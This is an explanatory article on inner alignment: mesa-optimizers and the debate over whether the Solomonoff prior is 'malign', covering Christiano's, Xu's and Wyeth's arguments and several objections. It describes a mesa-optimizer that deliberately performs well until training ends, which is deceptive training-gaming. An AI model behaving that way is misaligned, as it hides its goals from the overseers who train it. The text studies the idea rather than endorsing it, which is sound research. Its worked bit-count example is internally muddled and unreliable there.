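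A search can find a solution that its designers did not expect. Soares and Fallenstein recall an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. That circuit had no aims, but Yudkowsky noted in 2015 that a search might also find a program that is itself an optimiser, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues analysed such mesa-optimizers in detail. In Demski and Garrabrant's illustration, a search for something that makes pizza finds an optimiser that enjoys kneading dough. The two aims coincide during training. A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation might even deliberately perform well until training ends.

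Evolution is the usual example, since it selects for reproduction but has produced people who use contraceptives. Evolutionary psychologists such as John Tooby and Leda Cosmides were already arguing around 1990 that organisms follow habits that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than aiming at reproduction itself.

Testing can't fully rule out such a program. Demski and Garrabrant imagine looking for a program that prints only 1s, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, let BB(L) be the most steps any of them takes to print its first 0. Someone relying on observation alone must watch for BB(L) steps to be certain, and BB(L) grows faster than any computable function. This limit doesn't apply to someone who can read the code or who knows something about how the search chose it.

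### Agents inside the universal prior

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior has this problem too. It considers all programs, and some of them contain agents who might try to influence whoever uses it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

- The prior penalises programs for length but not for running time. A short program that computes a whole universe for an immense time therefore counts as simple.
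- Some simple universes probably give rise to intelligent life. Xu estimates 6 bytes for the rules of the Game of Life, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to life, and 2 for a rule that reads out one cell at regular intervals. To be safe, Xu allows between 10 and 1,000 bytes.
- Inhabitants who discover that their physics is simple can infer that programs in the prior compute their universe and output some part of it. They can also guess which places are easiest for a program to specify.
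- If they want influence elsewhere, they can look for universes where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. They work out what data that person has and write the same data in those places.
- A program that outputs one of these places has then predicted the person's data correctly, so it keeps its weight. At the crucial moment the inhabitants write a false continuation.

An honest program can also be short, and the shorter program gets more weight. In the example for Hutter's theory, the honest program used 1,000 bits for physics and 300 for finding the camera. The inhabitants need fewer bits to find the camera because they ignore most of the universe. Xu guesses that they need to consider only between one in a million and one in a billion universes, those whose version of the prior favours them, and only one decision in a thousand. That saves 30 to 40 bits. Suppose that their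 universe also takes 1,000 bits, and that specifying where they write takes another 50. If they save 40 bits, their program has 1,000 + 50 + 260 = 1,310 bits, and the honest program, at 1,300, has about a thousand times its weight. If they save 60 bits, their program has 1,290 bits and about a thousand times the weight of the honest one. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

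The blogger nostalgebraist raised the most basic objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study people who use a computable approximation. But a practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that has to compute whole galaxies before it predicts anything is extremely slow. The beings would also have to simulate a predictor that runs their own program, which means simulating themselves, always with a delay.

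One reader replied that manipulating a decision-maker doesn't require a copy of one, since an expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government decides whom to trust. Nostalgebraist answered that small errors can matter greatly when a system refers to itself, just as ignoring the thin layer of slow air around a wing gives badly wrong answers about flight. The panel example shows that rough knowledge is enough in some cases, but it doesn't establish this for beings that must reproduce a long string of data exactly.

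Another objection is that the simulators must eventually lose their influence if they make false predictions, because Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed never to fall more than 1,300 bits behind the honest program. But the simulators may need only one false prediction, if it affects a decision that people can't reverse. A review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and a world that reacts to the predictor's output isn't computable. The reviewer expects the problem to disappear once researchers have a good theory of embedded reasoning.

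That seems too hopeful. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that does know it is part of a universe. Aliens could build many real planets like Earth, each with the same predictor and the same data. Most of these predictors would then be on the aliens' planets, so one that reasoned well about its location would expect to see whatever the aliens had arranged. One could give more weight to predictors whose decisions matter more, but that requires knowing what matters before learning anything about the world.

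### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent discussion has moved away from the details of Solomonoff's prior. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argued that the danger applies to any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations would run simulations. A simulation can give such an agent a simple explanation of why it finds itself where it is, an advantage Kosoy also described in the AXRP interview. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) replaces the prior with an honest superintelligent oracle, whose forecasts go wrong once it starts to suspect that it is in a simulation.

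Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument. He thought that if good reasoning leads to the conclusion that we may be in a simulation, we should take that seriously too, so there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he came to think that Solomonoff's predictor makes a real mistake. It doesn't expect to be running on a computer, so it treats the inside of a star as no less likely a source of its data than a robot's camera. It therefore gives a low probability to being in a robot, but a higher one if the universe is full of beings who care about decision-makers. Wyeth compares this to a dualist who reasons, "I think, therefore God exists."

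He still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce life early, have enormous computing power to spare, and contain beings who care about universes they will never see. Their influence should also fade over time. They would have to intervene at moments that are easy to specify, and only about a thousand moments have descriptions shorter than ten bits, and about a million shorter than twenty. Such moments become rarer as history goes on, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against the simulators. Their influence would decline slowly, however, so the possibility of interference could affect the predictor's decisions for many years.

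Wyeth's post is the most recent in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate that Demski last edited in February 2026. Wyeth is unsure whether the question matters in practice for AI alignment, because any machine people could build would use only an approximation of the prior, and the argument may not apply to approximations.
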